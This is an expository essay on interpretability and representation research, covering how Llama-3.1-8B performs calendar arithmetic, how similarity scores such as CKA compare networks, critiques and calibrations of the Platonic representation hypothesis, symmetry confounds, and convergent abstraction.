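*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Llama-3.1-8B adds. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for days, hours and ordinary sums.

Feucht and colleagues looked for where the model combines its two inputs. For each task, they searched for a few directions in the activity that they could copy from one prompt to another to change only the month, the number of months to add, or the answer. On the last token of the prompt, the two inputs were separable just before the main processing step of layer 18, and the answer appeared just after it. Probes found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

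They then copied the answer from one task into another. Inserting activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Activity from a question whose answer was also February but whose sum was 2 would produce 2 instead. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never named a month. In the other direction, activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February". These tests are more convincing than the initial search, because the directions had been fitted to each task separately and not for such exchanges.

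A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, does much of the addition. Their activity repeats with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 as the sum increases, and none of them follows the calendar's period of 12. Feucht and colleagues first silenced these neurons and then, in a separate test, silenced all the others in that layer:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 |
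| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

So these neurons matter for all four tasks, and they can do most of that layer's work without its other neurons. Accuracy without these neurons is still well above chance, which means other parts of the network also contribute.

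Their steering experiment gives a similar but weaker result. Probes trained only on ordinary addition found the waves for each period, and changing those waves to match a new sum shifted the answers to questions about days, months and hours. But this required making the waves ten times stronger than usual, and it failed for some prompts. The experiment shows that the waves can influence the answer, but not that they determine it at their normal strength.

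The model's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. If Llama were rotating around a circle, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January. But it answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, and only 68 per cent when the sum was between 13 and 24. For many of the questions it got wrong, copying its activity into an ordinary addition problem showed that it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

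Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. The numbering of the days is also puzzling, because one experiment worked best if Monday counted as 5 and another if Saturday counted as 0.

Both sets of findings can be true. The model can read the starting month from the circle on the word "August", even though it does the addition later and in another form. The small transformers trained on modular addition computed with waves that fitted their modulus, but they had no other task. Llama learned from text full of ordinary sums, so it already had a way to add. Two models could therefore share the circle of months, which reflects the calendar's symmetry, even if one adds by rotating it and the other by counting in base ten.

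### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, offer the best evidence that the shape itself affects what Llama-3.1-8B does. They drew a smooth curve through the model's representations of the seven days in layer 28, close to the output, and moved the activity along it. As they moved it from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the preferred answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. But layer 28 comes well after the addition in layer 18, so the experiment shows how the model represents a finished answer and shows little about how it found that answer.

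The curve behaves differently in earlier layers. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity steadily around the circle in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also re-examined a finding by Engels and colleagues that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the point slightly towards Sunday, which had suggested that the circle represents continuous time. They confirmed the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the time of day that the model predicted by about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

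Whether a network uses a curve can also depend on the task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. Its representation of the numbers was curved, but changing the activity along a single straight direction was enough to control the answer. Using a straight direction is a sensible way to compare sizes, since a circle has no largest point.

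The prompt can even replace the geometry that a model learned in training. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the days of the week came in a scrambled order. In the largest model they tested (31 billion parameters), the activity at the end of the prompt followed the new order, with almost no trace of the usual one. When they replaced one day's activity with another's, the model named the day that came next in the scrambled order, so it was using the new arrangement. The usual order was still present in the activity on the word for the day itself. Some smaller models kept the usual circle of days throughout.

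## Comparing large trained models, and how symmetry distorts the comparison

In the experiments on months and numbers, researchers already expected to find a particular structure. For most of what a large model has learned, nobody knows what structure to expect. To compare two large models, researchers usually give both the same inputs, record their activity, and compute a similarity score, a number that measures how alike the two representations are. Most of the evidence that large networks are growing more alike consists of these scores.

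### What the scores compare

Researchers usually start from a similarity matrix, because comparing activity neuron by neuron fails when two networks have different numbers of neurons or represent the same circle of months rotated by different amounts. For $n$ inputs, the matrix is an $n \times n$ table whose entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the network's activity on $i$ with its activity on $j$. Rotating the whole representation changes the coordinates but not the dot products.

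Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two of these tables. It first subtracts each network's average activity, which gives tables $K$ and $L$. It then treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$
\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.
$$

A score of 1 means that the tables are the same up to scale. Other scores use less of the table:

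| Score | What it compares | What it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | The sizes of all the similarities | Rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The order of all pairs of inputs, from most to least alike | Also any distortion that keeps this order |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which $k$ inputs lie closest to each input | All exact distances, and the arrangement of everything further away |

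The last score is the average fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks.

A high similarity score requires more than a shared symmetry. Suppose one network places the months on a circle using a wave with one cycle a year, and another uses a wave with five cycles, which goes around the circle five times a year and puts June and August next to January. Both encode the month perfectly, but no month has a nearest neighbour in common across the two networks. Their CKA is exactly zero because the two waves are perpendicular. Networks that learn modular addition with different waves can therefore get low scores even though they work in the same way.

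### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained for different purposes, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models with various designs, training objectives and data sets. It grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard collection each could solve. Then, for each photograph in a set of pictures of places, it measured how many of the photograph's nearest neighbours were the same in the representations of different models in a group. The most capable models were the most alike.

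For the second comparison, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model. They then checked whether pictures that were close together in the vision model had captions that were close together in the language model. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. Those that shared more neighbours with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

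Huh and colleagues inferred that models will become more alike as they grow and learn more tasks. They also noted that the highest score was only 0.16. With ten neighbours per picture and 1,024 pictures, this means that two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours per picture, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

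Their theoretical argument resembles the one about word counts and the circle of months. Some training methods teach a network to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under ideal conditions, the dot products then become

$$
\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},
$$

which depends only on how often $a$ and $b$ occur together. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events shared either, the captions would occur together exactly as often as the pictures. A vision model and a language model would then have the same similarity matrix.

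Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover real captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the scores. The argument works well for colours. When they arranged colours by how often pairs of colours occur together in photographs, the layout was roughly the same as the one language models give to colour words, and both resembled human perception.

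### Calibrating the scores against chance

A rising score is evidence of growing agreement only if the score of unrelated networks doesn't rise too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that unrelated networks' CKA scores do rise. Maria Brbić, who leads the group at the Swiss university EPFL, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the group began by asking why two independent, untrained models should score above zero.

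One reason is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each input. Suppose two representations consist only of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, with $d$ numbers for each of $n$ inputs. Their CKA is then about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,024 inputs this gives:

| Numbers per input | CKA by chance | Shared neighbours by chance ($k = 10$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
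| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

With many random coordinates, the activity vectors for different inputs have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each similarity matrix then looks like the identity matrix, so the two matrices match. Width can also exaggerate real agreement. Gröger and colleagues proved, for a simple random model, that CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however little the two representations have in common.

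Depth adds to the problem because researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs of layers to compare. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each picture is next to a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
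2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, just as for the real captions.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ to

$$
s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right).
$$

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of large models scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from size.

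They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original families. For each score, they measured how strongly it correlated with the ability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an existing correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
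| Shared neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three scores, which compare the whole space, lost much or all of their trend, while the neighbourhood scores kept theirs. (Gröger and colleagues computed the Procrustes scores for DINOv2 models only, because that score takes a lot of computation with shuffling.) Ordinary CKA still had a correlation of 0.45, so its trend did not disappear. All 204 pairs remained more alike than chance on both kinds of score. Calibration therefore weakens the evidence that whole-space agreement *grows* with ability, but it doesn't show that the agreement is absent.

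Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs. After calibration, most pairs of models did no better than chance. The models agree to some extent on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle emphasised relations between things. The hypothesis doesn't determine the overall shape of a representation, since a circle of months and a badly bent loop can have the same nearest neighbours.

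### How near the neighbours are

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are roughly the closest one per cent, and they may not be very similar to the original. In a collection this small, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions to choose from. With that many options, a vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

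For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement is still possible in the larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to one per cent of the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the neighbourhood agreement that survived calibration is about broad categories. The tendency of better language models to score higher also disappeared with a million pictures and ten neighbours.

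Their more detailed analysis gives a less clear result. They computed RSA on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, both within each class and between the class averages. Within classes, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Between class averages, it was about 84 per cent. By this measure, the relative drop in agreement is only slightly larger for fine distinctions than for coarse ones.

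Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, although it partly continued for tests of text prediction and common sense. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists in newer language models, even after calibration, if the captions are informative enough. But it too reports far less agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

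The captions may distort the trend in another way, because a language model's response to a caption depends on both the scene and the wording. Some models represent different captions of one scene more consistently than other models do, and this consistency changes with model size. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that correcting for it changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of the trends. The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses rest on different scores computed in different settings, so *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes reporting which criteria a pair of models meets, on a range from weak to strict.

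### Molecules and materials

Models of molecules and materials allow a more direct test of symmetry, because the physics has exact symmetries. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some took a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, others used the positions of its atoms, and others handled proteins. The main similarity score combined CKA with shared neighbours.

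On familiar materials, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. Models that read strings also had representations somewhat similar to those of models that used atomic positions, and the similarity was greater than Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. This may be because a string specifies most of what matters about a small molecule near its resting shape, whereas a caption leaves out much of a picture.

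The comparison most relevant to symmetry is between two variants of the Orb V3 model. Neither has rotational symmetry built in, but the "conservative" variant is trained with a penalty that pushes it towards respecting rotations. Its representation strongly resembled those of models with the symmetry built in, while that of the "direct" variant, which was trained without the penalty, did not. Learning a symmetry and building it in can therefore lead to similar representations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the variants also differ in how they calculate forces. People also chose the symmetry in both cases, either by building it into the model or by adding the penalty.

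Models can have similar representations even when they perform poorly. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models of materials on unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them did badly, yet their representations became more alike in the information they contained, and the same information was missing from them. On familiar inputs, models with the same training data resembled each other most, but on unfamiliar ones the similarity depended on the models' design.

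### Language models that fail alike

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a similar pattern in language models. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models, and later added two larger ones. They then compared the models' representations on problems that most of the 14 got wrong and problems that most got right:

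| Comparison | CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.90 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.83 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.88 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.27 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.61 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.86 |

On science and misconceptions, the models were more alike on the problems they failed than on those they solved. On common sense there was almost no difference, and in mathematics they were more alike on the problems they solved. If models became alike by representing reality correctly, one would expect the mathematics pattern throughout. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

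The high scores need caution. These networks use far more numbers per input than there were problems, so width alone can produce a high CKA, and the score for untrained models shows that a value of 0.86 can involve little learning. The difference between hard and easy problems is more convincing, because both sets contained just over 200 problems and shared nearest neighbours gave the same ordering (0.65 against 0.58).

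It's less clear that the models reason differently. Usama and Chang divided the layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The later layers prepare the output, and the models have different vocabularies, so these layers could differ even between models that reached an answer in the same way. A probe trained on one model could also predict whether another was right with 66 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63 per cent of the time, so the probe had found little shared information. This weakens Usama and Chang's conclusion that models share this information without using it, which they based on the finding that removing the relevant directions changed at most 5.5 per cent of answers on average.

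### Four neurons on a ring

In all these cases, a score can exaggerate what two networks have in common. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) showed that symmetry can cause the opposite error, where two networks encode the same information equally well but have different similarity matrices.

Their smallest example has four neurons, and its inputs are directions around a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction, 90 degrees from the next neuron's. Its output is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The only remaining choice is the angle $\varphi$ of the first neuron's preferred direction. If all input directions are equally common and important, all values of $\varphi$ are equally good.

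We can place January, April, July and October at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compare two choices:

| Input | Activity of the four neurons, $\varphi = 0°$ | Activity of the four neurons, $\varphi = 45°$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| April | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| July | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| October | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

At 0 degrees, January and April activate different neurons, so their dot product is 0. At 45 degrees they share a neuron, and the dot product is $0.71 \times 0.71 = 0.5$. At an angle $\varphi$, it is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. January and July have a dot product of 0 at both angles.

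Turning the code loses no information. Because opposite neurons are never active together, the first neuron's output minus the third's is the cosine of the angle between the input and the first preferred direction, and the second's minus the fourth's is the sine. These two values determine the input for any $\varphi$, so the only change a later layer needs is a matching rotation of its weights.

But the two codes have different shapes. In the earlier formulas for four points, $c_0 = 1$, $c_1 = \sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ and $c_2 = 0$, so the cosine and sine waves have an eigenvalue of 1 and the alternating wave has $1 - 2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. At 0 degrees the alternating wave is as strong as the other two, and the four months form a tetrahedron. At 45 degrees the alternating wave vanishes, and the months form a flat square. The CKA between these two codes, on these four inputs, is $2/\sqrt{6}$,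 or about 0.82. Someone who read CKA as a measure of shared information would conclude that the networks differ in the information they carry.

### When the problem vanishes

Let $h(x)$ be the code's activity for input $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation of the circle. Rotating all the preferred directions by $g$ gives a new code, $h(g^{-1} \cdot x)$. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that the similarity matrix stays the same, for all inputs and every $g$, exactly when there is an orthogonal matrix $O(g)$ for each $g$ such that

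$$
h(g^{-1} \cdot x) = O(g)\,h(x) \quad \text{for every } x.
$$

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a space without changing lengths or angles. The condition therefore requires the symmetry to act on the whole representation as a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The proof uses the fact that two sets of vectors have the same dot products only if a rotation or reflection turns one set into the other.

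The ring of neurons meets this condition for a quarter-turn, which only makes the neurons swap roles. The ring doesn't meet it for a 45-degree turn, which changes the angle between the activity for January and the activity for April from 90 degrees to 60. This is because the ring's code replaces negative values with zero, and ordinary networks use similar rules. A code made only of the calendar's waves would meet the condition for every shift.

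Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also proved that turning the code doesn't change performance on any task that respects the symmetry, as long as the readout turns with the code. This holds even with noisy neurons, if the noise depends only on their responses. It doesn't hold for tasks that treat some directions as special, such as telling 6 from 9.

More neurons make the problem smaller. If each neuron still responds to half the circle and the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of four, the largest change in similarity is $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$. This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But the change can remain large if each neuron responds to only a narrow range of directions. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In networks with 15 neurons, noisy training aligned the neurons along four directions. In a separate experiment, also with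 15 neurons, a penalty on activity silenced all but four. With further noisy training, $\varphi$ kept drifting, and the similarity matrix changed with it.

### Rotated images

The effect also appears when a network has to learn the circle of rotations from images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The hidden neurons came to respond to limited ranges of angles, spread roughly evenly around the circle, and the offset of these ranges differed from run to run.

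Among runs with 15 active neurons, the CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset was almost unrelated to how well a network reconstructed the images (a correlation of 0.03). Much of the variation in CKA therefore reflected where the neurons happened to be rather than how well the networks encoded the images.

They also examined three standard vision models, including DINOv2. Rotating an image moved its representation along a curved path, and the similarities along that path depended on the starting angle. This shows that large models can fail the condition, but not that the failure matters much when comparing different models, because each model was compared only with itself at different starting angles. It may also be useful for these models to represent upright images differently.

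Calibration by shuffling can't correct this error, because it shows how high unrelated networks would score but doesn't raise a score that a difference in offset has lowered. Someone who knows the symmetry could rotate one network's inputs through every angle and keep the best match. Like the search over layers, this search raises the scores that unrelated networks can reach by chance, so the shuffled comparisons would have to include it too. Without knowing the symmetry, we can't tell whether a low score means that two networks encode different things or only that their neurons divide the same circle at different points.

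## What agreement between networks would show

Suppose researchers had a similarity score free of these distortions, and it still showed that large networks agree. At least four causes could explain the agreement, and they make different predictions:

| Cause | Agreement should survive a change of | Agreement should weaken after a change of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A symmetry of the world | Data source, sensors, architecture, training method | The world itself, for example in a simulation without the symmetry |
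| A regularity found only in human-made data | Architecture, training method | The people or conventions behind the data |
| Shared architecture | Data source | Architecture |
| The training process | Data source, within limits | The optimizer, or penalties such as weight decay |

The causes can also combine. The circle of months, for example, reflects the calendar, but an autoencoder with enough dimensions doesn't form it.

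Existing comparisons of trained models only partly separate these causes. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architectural family was a better predictor of how well language models matched than data source or training organisation. But architecture tends to go with particular data and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Concepts from related topics clustered reliably in three of four models, but synonyms with dissimilar wording did so in only one. This suggests that the similarity between the models reflects which words occur together more than what the words mean.

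*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment in vision. The researchers trained three modern architectures from scratch on ImageNet and, within each architecture, varied only how finely the labels divided the images. Networks trained on coarse labels matched human brain activity and perceptual judgments at least as well as networks trained on all 1,000 classes. Agreement with people therefore didn't require one particular architecture or fine-grained labels. All the networks still learned from photographs that people had taken, so either the world or human choices about what to photograph could explain the result.

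Some theorems trace agreement between networks to the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports proofs, for several kinds of training objective, that networks converge on matching representations if they reach the best possible loss and the data are generated in a suitable way. Other theorems trace agreement to the training process and involve a different kind of symmetry.

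### Symmetries of the weights

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. For example, in a network whose layers only multiply by matrices, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doubles the unit's activity but doesn't change the output.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, showed that such symmetries can lead to a perfect match between networks even if the data have no symmetry. They studied deep linear networks, in which every layer is a matrix, and placed fixed matrices before and after each network to represent the rest of a larger one. Two such networks learn to predict the same noisy labels. They may differ in depth, width and starting weights, and may receive different versions of the inputs, as long as an invertible matrix maps one version to the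 other.

Almost all the weights that fit the data best give representations that don't match, because one can insert any invertible matrix between two layers and cancel it in the next. The method of training breaks the tie. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after looking at a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, this randomness and the finite step size $\eta$ add a penalty to the loss:

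$$
\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell \rVert^2,
$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla_\theta\, \ell$ is its gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which that example pulls on the weights. Among solutions that fit equally well, SGD favours those where single examples pull least.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Network A has to reproduce both, and the labels contain independent noise of the same size. Its hidden layer holds $(a x_1, b x_2)$, and the next layer divides by $a$ and $b$. Any nonzero $a$ and $b$ fit equally well, but the penalty is proportional to

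$$
a^2 + b^2 + \frac{1}{a^2} + \frac{1}{b^2}.
$$

Large hidden values increase the pull on the second layer's weights, and small ones increase the pull on the first layer's. The penalty is smallest at $a = b = 1$.

Network B receives $x_1$ in different units, so its numbers are ten times as large. This multiplies the last two terms of the penalty by 50.5. Since it affects both in the same way, $a$ and $b$ remain equal. Weight decay has a different effect:

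| What breaks the tie | $(a, b)$ in network A | $(a, b)$ in network B | CKA between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | (1, 1) | (2.67, 2.67) | 1 |
| Weight decay alone | (1, 1) | (3.16, 1) | 0.77 |

Under SGD, the change of units affects only the overall scale, which CKA ignores. Under weight decay, it changes the shape of the representation.

Ziyin and Chuang proved that, in the general case, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. Huh and colleagues had suggested that models agree because of greater capacity, a preference for simple solutions, or training on many tasks, but this proof assumes none of these. The shared representation still depends on the data, through the function the networks learn and the noise in the labels.

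The result first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which summarizes it as "Irreversibility enables universal representation learning." When training follows gradient flow, with infinitely small steps and no random batches, these parameter symmetries produce conserved quantities, for a reason related to Noether's theorem. The starting weights fix their values, so two networks with different starting weights usually end up with different representations. Under SGD the quantities are no longer conserved, and the influence of the starting weights can disappear.

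Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the perfect match, including weight decay and gradient flow. Another is to give each network inputs with information that the other's inputs lack, as with pictures and captions. The proof describes the best solutions under the penalised loss but doesn't show that SGD reaches them, though experiments with deep linear networks have confirmed the match. The theorem doesn't explain why large models agree, because those models are not linear and engineers usually train them with weight decay. It does show that even a perfect score could depend on the training method.

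### Same function, different geometry

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (September 2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues studied parameter symmetries in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. These symmetries change the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

A network's similarity matrix is a sum of terms, one for each neuron. Adding a neuron with an output weight of zero doesn't change the function the network computes, but it adds a term to the matrix. If the neuron's input weights are large, that term can dominate the matrix.

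They illustrated this with networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. By adding and rescaling neurons, they built networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also built networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated matrices.

The range of possible scores grows with width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. For ReLU networks and 100 typical images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation between a network's similarity matrix and any chosen one arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. This weakens the argument that large models agree because harder tasks have fewer solutions. If models grow along with their tasks, the extra neurons can offset any reduction in the range of solutions.

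These results describe networks that could exist, and training may never produce most of them. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest total weights gives a unique geometry, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. This is compatible with Ziyin and Chuang's finding that weight decay breaks the match, because Theiss and colleagues compared networks that compute the same function of the same inputs. Networks A and B receive different inputs, so they have to compute different functions of them, and weight decay gives each a definite but different geometry.

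### Convergent evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses biology to argue that agreement can be real but still depend on shared circumstances. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because that shape suits fast swimming. But all three have a backbone. Squid, which also hunt in the sea, have no backbone and look quite different.

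Similarly, learners should share concepts to the extent that they share an environment, tasks and constraints. The essay predicts that any aliens would discover arithmetic and geometry because they are subject to the same physics. They would also have concepts like "container" and "tool" if they lived at a human scale, and concepts like "chair" and "money" if they studied Earth.

Image classifiers mostly agree with people on ordinary photographs, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) notes that such changes often fool other networks, including ones with different architectures, but don't fool people nearly as much. The networks therefore agree with one another on something that people don't see.

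Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that one reason is that people's eyes constantly move, so a person sees an object through a stream of shifted and blurred views, while a classifier usually learns from single sharp images. They gave their classifier four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with added noise and small changes in position, contrast and colour. This encourages the network to treat blurring and small shifts as irrelevant to what the picture shows. They also combined predictions from several layers.

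Attacks on this classifier often changed the picture in ways that made sense to people. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that a network can learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants from internet images, but only if its design makes it consistent across scales.

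A later test weakens this example. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the way the classifier combined its layers made it hard for standard attacks to find the most damaging changes. They designed attacks that avoid this problem, again changing each colour value by at most 3 per cent of its range:

| Picture collection | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | After the standard attack | After the adapted attacks |
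| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 89% | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 64% | 48% | 14% |

Some of the changes looked meaningful to people, so training at several resolutions may bring a network's features closer to human ones. But even with this training, small changes still fool the classifier, so optimization can find images on which its concepts differ from human ones.

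The essay is about a more consequential concept, that of good. Some people take the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, as a sign that training finds a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the learned concept matches the human one only in ordinary cases, strong optimization could exploit the differences, as attacks on classifiers do.

### Are the pressures universal?

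One commenter on the essay replied that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since any learner benefits from predicting well and using little time and memory. The commenter added that the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting if agents had to share more than that. Another commenter pointed out that the physics of flight and the repeated evolution of wings are aspects of the same phenomenon, because wings would not keep evolving if the physics didn't allow flight.

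The reply is reasonable, but these pressures may not select a single summary. Weight decay pushes networks to economise, yet networks A and B learned different geometries under it only because one input was in different units. Their hidden layers carry the same information, since stretching one gives the other. The networks therefore share a concept if sharing one requires only the same information, as it does for natural latents, but not if it requires the same similarities between inputs. Learners with different tasks, such as predicting video frames and matching photographs, may not even keep the same information.

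In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood makes the stronger objection that any convergence comes almost entirely from similarities between the learners. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never seen a laptop won't have a concept of one. To show the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, while another scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will find "top half" useful and the second will find "edge" useful. A player with unlimited memory needs neither concept, because it can list what to do at every square.

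A defender of natural abstractions replied that different sensors delay convergence but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if learners with different goals and constraints didn't converge, provided that the learners needed fairly general abilities and acquired them. This makes the claim testable in principle, but its supporters could always blame a failure on the learners not being capable enough. A more specific prediction is that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Weaker learners may use only some of them, but shouldn't use a continuous range of concepts in between.

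The grid game doesn't test this well. If each square starts black or white at random, no part of the grid gives information about any other, so there are no shared patterns for a natural latent to explain. "Top half" matters only because the scoring rule uses it. The game would count against the hypothesis if its world had patterns of its own and players with different goals didn't learn the same ones.

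### Agents that have to agree

Symmetry can also result from agreement. Möller and Polani (2023), in *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, simulated agents on a grid with a scent source at its centre. Each agent can sense the direction of the source and move one square at a time. After 15 steps, its memory should contain as much information as possible about where it started. An agent with four memory states, for example, might divide the grid into four triangles that meet at the centre.

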